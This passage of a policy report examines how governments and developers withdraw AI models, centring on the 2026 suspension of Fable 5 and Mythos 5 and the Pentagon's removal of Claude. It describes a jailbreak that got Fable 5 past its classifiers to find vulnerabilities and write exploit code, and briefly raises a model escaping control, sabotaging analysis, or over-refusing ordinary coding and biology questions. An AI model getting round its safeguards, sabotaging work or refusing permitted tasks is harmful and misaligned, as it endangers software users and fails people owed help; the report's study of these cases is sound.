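| US export controls | The Commerce Department | A national security or foreign policy reason, which it need not publish | Effects on the US economy count; foreign users' losses do not |
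| Anthropic's draft bill (not law) | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe | Yes, the court must consider them |

*Article 93*, published by the European Commission, allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. Before the Commission can request safety measures, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU widely. The text does not repeat this condition for withdrawal. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. According to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission can use its enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. These powers also include fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

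Users' losses could still influence a decision under Article 93, because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate. A provider could argue that withdrawal went too far if a filter would have removed the danger. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a passage of the Act that also gives providers procedural rights borrowed from EU product rules. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent. They don't give its customers a hearing, so the Commission might learn about customers' losses mainly from the provider, which has reasons to emphasise them.

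US export controls can take effect much faster. In its June letter, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

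The government did not publish the letter, and Anthropic said it had received no detailed written evidence. it-daily's *After Claude Fable 5 Ban* traces the letter's legal basis to a classification introduced in January 2025 as part of a framework for controlling the spread of AI, but outsiders cannot check this without the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it US policy to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy. The Act also exempts most export control decisions from the usual form of court review, so a customer would struggle to challenge one.

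The June order surprised companies partly because the White House had just chosen a voluntary approach. On 2 June, an executive order asked developers to submit new models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. It explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), but critics said the export controls amounted to licensing. *The Anthropic episode*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that officials probably used export controls because they had no other legal tool immediately available. If so, they may have wanted to stop everyone from using the models, not only foreigners.

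### The court test in Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for replacing this kind of improvisation with legal authority for governments to block dangerous deployments. The company later circulated a bill in Congress based on its proposals. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the version that Politico published. That version would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model's release or use if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

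According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The risk test partly addresses his objection, because a court could not act without finding a catastrophe imminent. But once the risk passes the $1 billion mark, the test does not require a judge to consider whether the damage would be $1 billion or $100 billion.

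This could make a widely used model much harder to block. In the earlier example, withdrawing a model with 10,000 customers costs them $780 million. A judge who weighed that against $1 billion of damage could justify the withdrawal only if the catastrophe were at least 78% likely. When the model had only 500 customers, a withdrawal would have cost $11.5 million, and a chance of about 1.2% would have been enough. The draft does not require judges to make this calculation, but a developer's lawyers would have a strong reason to present the customers' losses in court.

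Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role, saying that a court should be able to act quickly in an emergency but that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse after losing two models to an order whose evidence it said it had not seen in detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He points out that the government did this to Fable 5, but without a proper procedure or a quick way to challenge the decision in court.

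The draft might not have prevented the June order. Stanciuc says it would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If Cimino is right, officials could still avoid the court by using an export control. Hashim considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, partly because it makes dangerous models much harder to block.

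### How other governments reacted

Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that before the June order, Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for software weaknesses. The EU had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that ENISA and NATO were among those that lost access without notice.

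Britain spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that US officials indicated any relaxation would probably apply worldwide. The EU also appealed to the US government, since Anthropic could not restore access by itself.

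Politicians elsewhere treated the order as a warning about dependence on the United States. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that public figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described access to frontier models as "critical infrastructure". French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, a French AI developer. Most of these reactions concerned who could cut off the models rather than whether they were dangerous, but Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was better off without the models because their safeguards were inadequate.

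The Commission turned some of these concerns into policy in its July action plan. It promised guidance by the end of 2026 on how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The guidance will include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access, but it will not oblige developers to provide access. The Commission will also consider buying access jointly with member states. The plan also describes the Commission's own power to have a model withdrawn.

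The contingency measures could make a future withdrawal less disruptive, for instance if hospitals and power companies have already tested a fallback model. Guaranteed access could make it more disruptive by encouraging organisations to rely on a model they expect to keep. AI Frontiers goes further and suggests that Europe host more of the computing power that American developers need, so that cutting Europe off would hurt those companies too. This would discourage arbitrary restrictions, but it would also make a justified withdrawal more damaging.

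Europe's wish for early access could also weaken its regulators. Bertuzzi reports that leading developers have preferred to let Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory power, test their models. If the Commission ordered a model off the market, developers might be less willing to show it their next models.

Other countries can also look for suppliers that Washington does not control. The German Marshall Fund reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, though not what Mythos 5 does. Displacement would rise if the Chinese models had the same dangerous abilities.

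### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the June order, the US government restricted another developer's models before customers had built anything on them. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company said that, at the government's request, it would first release the models to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. It planned a wider release within weeks and said this kind of vetting should not become the long-term default, according to Quartz (2026).

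The government got what it wanted from OpenAI with a request, but it had used a legal order to stop access to Fable 5. This difference fits the argument that a model is easier to restrict before people depend on it. But OpenAI may have had little choice, because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Forrester's *Total Recall* concluded that the June order made the voluntary testing framework seem mandatory.

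Chatham House points out that restrictions just before release do not slow the development of new models. It also warns that excluding foreign safety institutes leaves fewer people to gather evidence about a model's risks. This weakens the case for a limited release.

### Why dependence did not stop the June order

Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* describes the June order as the first time a government had blocked access to a live foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build products on). The order disproves the strongest version of the lock-in argument, that no government will withdraw a model once people use it. But it was a relatively easy test, because Fable 5 had been available for three days and Forrester found that most businesses had not yet meaningfully built it into their products. AI Frontiers adds that other models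 were good enough for most European users, and that European governments and critical infrastructure did not yet rely heavily on American models.

Most of the losses the order required would also have fallen on foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. The order is therefore weak evidence that a government would withdraw a model that its own hospitals, companies and agencies had relied on for a year.

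The government lifted the order in less than three weeks. Security experts and allies had pressed it to do so, but Anthropic had also strengthened Fable 5's safeguards, so the pressure may not have caused the reversal. Britain failed to win an exemption, which suggests that even a close ally had little influence on its own.

Dependence led to resistance and to demands for guaranteed access. The security experts wanted the order lifted, and Britain wanted an exemption from it. The EU negotiated to get its access back, then began planning for the next interruption. Those plans may have the longer-lasting effect, because a government that has been promised access can demand that the developer or Washington honour the promise, even when the model really is dangerous.

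## Two removals of Claude models in 2026

Twice in 2026, orders from the US government ended people's access to Claude models. In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user three days after releasing them and within five hours of receiving an order. The Defense Department, which had used Claude since 2024, told its staff in March to remove every Anthropic product and needed about seven months to finish. This contrast is consistent with the idea that dependence makes a model harder to remove, but the cases also differ in ways that have little to do with dependence.

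### One evening in June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who use it to defend their systems. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything resembling help with a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

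Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main resellers, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, contacted the White House with a warning, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

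Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported two compatible accounts of Friday 12 June. An official said that officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models, citing a national security threat without explaining it. Anthropic kept the models running.

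The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shut out Americans as well because it could not check anyone's nationality in real time. That evening the programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. At 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, the script received an error instead of a reply, with a message from Anthropic telling users to switch to Opus 4.8.

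Anthropic's other models kept working. The State of AI reported that new requests fell back to another model, but sessions already under way began to fail. Software that called Fable 5 directly, as Willison's script did, got only the error unless its programmers had prepared an alternative.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Officials believed that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic told them the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things, but Fortune (2026) reported that this did not change their minds. A senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to the entertainment site We Got This Covered, a weak source for such an important claim. Another official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate,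 according to IAPP. The administration also accused the company of recklessness, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Semafor linked the order to worries about Chinese access to Mythos, though Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

The government could have been right to act even if the flaws Amazon found were minor. Anthropic thought the underlying model was too capable to release without Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon had partly bypassed them. Nobody could be sure by Friday evening how much further the same technique might go. If an attacker had found out first, a later fix would not have undone the damage.

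In its statement that night, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it had seen turned up only minor, known vulnerabilities. Outside testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The company doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that if one were enough to justify recalling a model, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

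Anthropic then tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack demonstration. If these results are right, displacement was close to 100% for anything Amazon had shown, so withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost no harm of that kind.

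The tests don't rule out the government's larger worry. Anthropic ran them itself, after the order, and they cover only what Amazon did with the jailbreak, not what others might have done with it. But later evidence somewhat favours the company. CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the suspension, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Officials have not published the evidence that persuaded them to act, so outsiders cannot check whether it went beyond Amazon's examples.

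Anthropic also objected that the government was recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. O'Brien and colleagues had predicted that developers would feel this kind of pressure as adoption grew, and in this case it appeared after three days. But Anthropic denied that the model was dangerous, so its refusal to act voluntarily does not show that it would have kept the model running for customers' sake if it had agreed with the government about the risk.

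### A stricter filter and a gradual return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, Fortune reported. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the talks had made "significant progress", and the government let it restore Mythos 5 to some American users. These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. It returned to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds a little later, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

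During the suspension, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user is told and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. In effect, the two sides replaced a shutdown with a filter on one of the model's abilities, which is a much milder measure on O'Brien and colleagues' scale.

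Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Within days of the model's return, some users complained that it handled fewer coding tasks than before the suspension and refused basic questions in biology. For these users, the effects of the jailbreak continued after the suspension ended. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

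The classifier may not have been the only reason for the settlement. Bove points out that Anthropic had recently filed paperwork for its share sale, which open hostility with the administration could have disrupted. Investors would also have worried that the government might switch off Anthropic's models again. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable 5 was in "alignment" with American interests, which could refer to much more than one jailbreak. When Anthropic announced the new classifier, it also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research.

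### No count of what customers lost

Nobody seems to have published a figure for what the suspension cost customers, or for how many moved to another developer. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not quantify it.

Most customers probably lost little. On 8 June they had all been working without Fable 5, many of them with Opus 4.8 or another Claude model, and they could go back to that setup. Their old prompts still existed and their tests still passed. In the earlier example with invented figures, a customer that lost its model for 18 days paid $60,000 to switch and another $18,000 because the substitute was worse. A Fable 5 customer that returned to its previous model would have paid only about $18,000.

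Some users probably lost more. Anyone whose long-running job failed that Friday night had to start it again. Mythos 5's partners lost a tool for finding software flaws that no other available model could match, which helps explain why security experts and foreign governments objected so quickly.

Anthropic and the cloud companies may have better private figures. Their records of what happened to Fable 5's customers on 13 June would be the best evidence so far of how many companies have a working fallback model, because nobody had time to prepare.

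### How Claude became part of military work

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. It was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, and until early 2026 the only large language model publicly known to run on them. The Department of Defense vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

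One of the military's most important uses of Claude was in Maven, a platform made by the software company Palantir that supports intelligence analysis and choosing targets. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), which relays BBC reporting, describes Claude sorting satellite images and drone footage and helping analysts pick out possible targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude was layered on top of other software and had no connection that would let it fire a weapon.

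This arrangement ended in a dispute over contract terms. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. The department held that the military should decide how to use a lawful tool, within the limits of the law, and that a private supplier should have no veto over operations.

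On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. This second threat implied that the military could not do without Claude, even though the first treated Claude as something it had to get rid of.

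Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and similar agencies. Hegseth told Anthropic to keep supplying its services during the phase-out. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then signed an internal memo ordering commanders to remove the company's products within 180 days. That put the deadline at the start of September.

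### What had to change besides the model

A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that replacing one model with another was simple. The slow part was dealing with everything the department had built around Claude.

The department also had no approved substitute for classified work. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available only on unclassified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, but those models still had to pass the military's security reviews. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor expected it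 to take months. In mid-March, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

A source told Reuters that Palantir would also have to replace the model in Maven and rebuild parts of its software. Many of Maven's prompts and workflows had been created with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Developers elsewhere in the department stood to lose agents they had made to search huge amounts of data.

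The Reuters report, which Air Force Times carried in March, describes staff who delayed replacing Claude because they were still building new workflows with it. One IT contractor said career technology staff hated the order because they had finally persuaded military users to trust AI. An official said that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", and that some had gone back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. These people spoke anonymously, and those who objected to the order had more reason than others to talk to a reporter, so their accounts don't show how common the resistance was.

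A hurried change also brings new risks. Experienced users had learned where Claude tended to go wrong and which answers to double-check. Kahn warned that they might keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones, and that they could trust the new model too much in the early months.

Other agencies dropped Claude much faster under the same presidential order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Ten defence startups backed by J2 Ventures also stopped using Claude for defence work within days and were looking for replacements, according to Capital Brief. Most of these organisations probably used Claude as a chat assistant or programming tool outside classified systems. These cases show that carrying out a ban on a supplier doesn't have to take months, though nobody recorded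 how much work the organisations lost by acting so quickly.

### Ninety per cent moved, then a month more

By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows. In July it was aiming to finish by the end of September, about a month after the original deadline, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He was referring to classified systems, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), so his figure may not be comparable with the June figure.

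Michael also said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But several of the BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude until early October to process intelligence, including for operations against Iran. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carries the BBC's report in Spanish, says the department used Claude through Maven for this kind of analysis.

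Both accounts could be true if Palantir had installed new models in Maven by the summer but some users or connected systems, perhaps part of the remaining 10%, still relied on Claude. Michael may also have overstated the progress, as he had led the department's side of the dispute and had reason to make the change sound easy. Or the BBC's sources may have been describing a few remaining uses of Claude. They were anonymous, and one, a former official, stressed how painful it would be to remove software so deeply embedded in other systems. Public evidence doesn't settle the matter, but a department official confirmed to the BBC in early October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

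Seven months was a month longer than the order allowed but far less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had thought certification might take. Perhaps his estimate was too high, or the department sped up its reviews because its leaders wanted Claude gone. Some of the work may also have ended instead of moving to a replacement, as it did for the staff who went back to Excel. Michael's 90% figure doesn't measure how well the replacements perform.

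Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. But a contractor had told Reuters in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That comparison is mainly about GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, where the official could not build agents or connect AI to email, so it is poor evidence of what the military lost by giving up Claude on its classified networks.

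Michael also thought the department had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. It now uses several. If one turned out to be dangerous, the department would already have other approved models, so removing it should be easier than this removal was.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, the federal district court in northern California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. It also found that the designation did not meet the requirements of the law it was based on. The judge noted that a day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a security risk, Michael had written to Anthropic's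 chief executive that they were "very close" to a contract.

The August ruling did not bring Claude back. An injunction in March had suspended the government's measures but left the department free to choose another supplier, and the August ruling also accepted that it could. On 3 September, a senior department official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

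In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, describing Anthropic's likely losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November.

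The majority's concern applies to withdrawal in general. A customer that relies on a model for dangerous work has reason to fear any limit that could stop the model at the wrong moment, including a safety limit. Hegseth argued that the military should avoid a supplier that insists on such limits. If other large customers agree, developers that want their business will be under pressure to give up ways of stopping a model. In this case the fear had little to do with a remote shutdown, since the district court found that Anthropic could not switch off the copies already running on the department's systems.

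Anthropic told the district court that the full set of restrictions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it, and one partner had already replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. These were Anthropic's own estimates as a litigant, and the March injunction limited the damage. They also measure the cost of a political conflict, because customers feared the government's reaction rather than the model.

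### Comparing the two removals

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use | Three days | More than a year |
| What users lost | Two models | Every Anthropic product |
| Who gave the order | The Commerce Department, to the developer | The President and the customer's own leaders |
| Substitute | Opus 4.8, already running | None on classified networks at first |
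| New certification | Not for most customers | Needed for classified systems |
| Notice | None | 180 days |
| Time taken | Under five hours | About seven months |

The age of each deployment mattered mainly because it affected how much people had built around the model. Fable 5's customers had only three days to write prompts for it, and many had probably written none. The department's staff had spent more than a year fitting Claude into Maven, making agents and learning how the model behaved. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, far more than used Claude in the military, yet Fable 5 was much easier to remove. This supports the distinction between how widely people use a model and how deeply they depend on it.

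The available substitutes may have mattered just as much. A Fable 5 customer could return to a model its staff had already tested, from the same supplier and under the same contract. The department had to bring in new suppliers and get their models through security reviews before it could move anything classified. Under those rules, even a lightly used model would have been slow to replace. Some of the seven months was therefore due to certification rather than dependence.

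A third difference was who controlled the removal. Anthropic ran Fable 5 itself or could ask its resellers to cut it off, so users had no way to delay. In the department, removal needed the cooperation of the people who were losing the tool, and some of them stalled. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it in an evening, even if customers depend on it heavily. Those customers would suffer more than Fable 5's users did, but they could not slow the shutdown by themselves.

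The government also set different terms depending on who would bear the loss. It gave Anthropic and its customers no time to prepare for the June order, but allowed its own military six months to stop using Claude and then took seven. Officials saw the danger behind the June order as immediate, so they had more reason to hurry. But Hegseth had also called Anthropic a risk to national security, and the military kept using Claude during combat for months afterwards. Either the military depended on Claude too heavily to stop, or its leaders did not believe the model was dangerous.

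The court record better supports the second explanation. The department objected to Anthropic's terms and public criticism, and eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. The department's seven months therefore show how long an orderly move took when nobody feared the old model. If the danger had been real, the department might have accepted more disruption and finished sooner. The removal of Fable 5 is an equally poor guide to a typical emergency, because few dangerous models will be only three days old when somebody discovers the problem.

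Two cases are too few to separate the effect of dependence from the effects of certification, available substitutes and who could switch the model off, because all four differed between the cases. Comparing the military with the civilian agencies helps a little, because the agencies received the same presidential order about the same supplier and cut off Claude within days. This suggests that the ban itself did not cause the military's delay. But the agencies also differed from the military in how deeply they had built Claude into their work and how strictly they had to certify a replacement.

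Neither case forced anyone to decide whether to withdraw a model that they believed was dangerous but could not easily do without. The Defense Department came closest to facing that decision. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that in March, while Claude was in use in the war with Iran, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". If someone had discovered that month that Claude was sabotaging the analysis, commanders would have had to either switch it off with no approved replacement on their classified networks or keep using it and check its work by hand.

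## Older cases: medicines, telecoms equipment, aircraft and LIBOR

Regulators have dealt before with products that were dangerous but hard to do without. For more than a decade, US officials let banned factories keep selling some medicines to Americans for fear of shortages. They also left Chinese equipment in rural phone networks for years after Congress decided to pay for its removal. But they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of its second crash. Together with British regulators, they also ended LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars.

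### Medicines from banned factories

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ban a foreign factory from sending medicines to the United States if inspectors find serious problems there. In June 2025, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica revealed that the FDA had been making exceptions since at least 2013. The agency had let in more than 150 drugs or ingredients from over 20 banned factories, nearly all of them in India. Inspectors had found mould, foul water and fraudulent testing at these factories.

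One of them was Sun Pharma's factory in Halol, in western India. In 2014, inspectors saw water dripping into buckets in an area that was supposed to be sterile. The company promised reforms, and the FDA kept accepting its drugs while later inspections turned up more problems. The agency banned the factory in December 2022 but immediately exempted more than a dozen of its drugs, as ProPublica reported in a second investigation. Inspectors who returned in June 2025 found almost the same faults. Five drugs were still exempt, including treatments for brain cancer and prostate cancer.

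A small team responsible for preventing shortages had a say whenever the FDA's compliance staff wanted to penalise a factory. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre for more than two decades, approved the exemptions until she left that post in 2020, and they continued under her successor. Some compliance staff argued for total bans. Peter Baker, a former inspector, blamed the FDA for approving so many products from companies with poor records. "They grew to be monsters and now we can't go back," he said.

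The shortages that officials feared did happen. In 2023, a manufacturer closed a factory that made a large share of the country's cisplatin, a common cancer drug, to fix problems an FDA inspection had found. Hospitals switched to a similar drug, carboplatin, which soon ran short too. GAO's *Drug Shortages* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, cites a survey from that May in which 70% of cancer centres were short of cisplatin and 93% were short of carboplatin. About one centre in six said the carboplatin shortage had delayed treatment.

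The FDA persuaded other companies to make more cisplatin and let one import 14 batches from abroad. The White House's *Strengthening the Supply Chain for Cancer Drugs* (2023) reports that supply was back to nearly 100% of its earlier level by September 2023. But GAO dates the end of the cisplatin shortage to June 2024, and carboplatin was still short that December. Citeline's *US FDA Balances Urgent Need For Platinum Chemotherapies* describes quality failures at Intas, the Indian company that owned the closed factory. When the FDA banned two Intas factories in 2023, it exempted more than 50 of their products.

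Fallback models could run short, as carboplatin did. A substitute may be sufficient for one customer's emergency but not when everyone needs it at once. If a developer withdrew a popular AI model, rivals might not have enough computers to serve all its customers.

The FDA told ProPublica that it protected patients by requiring extra tests on exempted drugs before they left the factory, with outside experts checking the results. A former official involved in the exemptions called the odds of an unsafe or ineffective drug "tiny". But some of these factories had been banned partly for giving the FDA unreliable test results. At Halol, inspectors had found in 2019 that staff could edit results without supervision. The FDA did not routinely test the drugs itself, which Woodcock attributed to tight budgets.

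ProPublica found more than 600 complaints to the FDA about exempted drugs from three of the factories. The complaints cited about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths, though the drugs may not have caused any of these harms. Without testing or follow-up, nobody can say whether the exemptions saved more patients than they harmed. In terms of the earlier formula, officials had a fair idea of *W* but very little idea of *p*. Woodcock also made an argument about displacement, saying that without the exemptions the FDA might have had to turn to a "totally unknown manufacturer", whose drugs could have been worse.

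Officials had more reason to worry about shortages than about bad batches. Congress criticised the FDA over shortages and has required yearly reports on them since 2012, whereas a patient harmed by a contaminated pill might never learn that the pill was the cause. The agency didn't mention the import exemptions in those reports until 2024, and then only in a footnote. In September 2025, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's committee on aging asked the FDA how it weighed the risk of a shortage when granting an exemption (Scott and Gillibrand, 2025).

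The FDA now counts these exemptions among the cases where it relaxed its rules to prevent or ease shortages, but it doesn't list them separately. Its *Drug Shortages CY 2025* gives 78 such cases in 2025, down from 107 the year before. The FDA says it helped prevent 330 shortages in 2025, partly by relaxing its rules, but outsiders cannot check how many would otherwise have happened. In November 2026, it announced that it would test more medicines bought from pharmacies and wholesalers, but it has not said how many (Roy, 2026, *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*).

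An AI developer could grant similar exemptions by keeping a dangerous model available to hospitals and other essential users. The FDA ended some of its exemptions once it no longer feared a shortage, but others lasted for years, so a developer should set an end date and look for harm in the meantime. A laboratory can test each batch of a drug before anyone takes it, but a developer has no safe batch to release because every customer of a hosted model uses the same weights. A dangerous model can also harm people who never use it. However, a developer can monitor how exempted customers use a model far more closely than the FDA can follow patients.

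### Huawei and ZTE equipment

Many small American phone and internet companies, known as carriers, built their networks with inexpensive equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. US officials feared that China's government could use the equipment to spy on Americans or disrupt communications. A law enacted in March 2020 set up a programme, run by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to pay carriers to remove and replace it.

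Congress provided $1.9 billion to reimburse carriers, about 38% of their approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Carriers could not switch off the old equipment before replacing it, because their customers would have lost service and some had no other provider. Meanwhile, most of the equipment that officials considered a security threat kept carrying calls and data.

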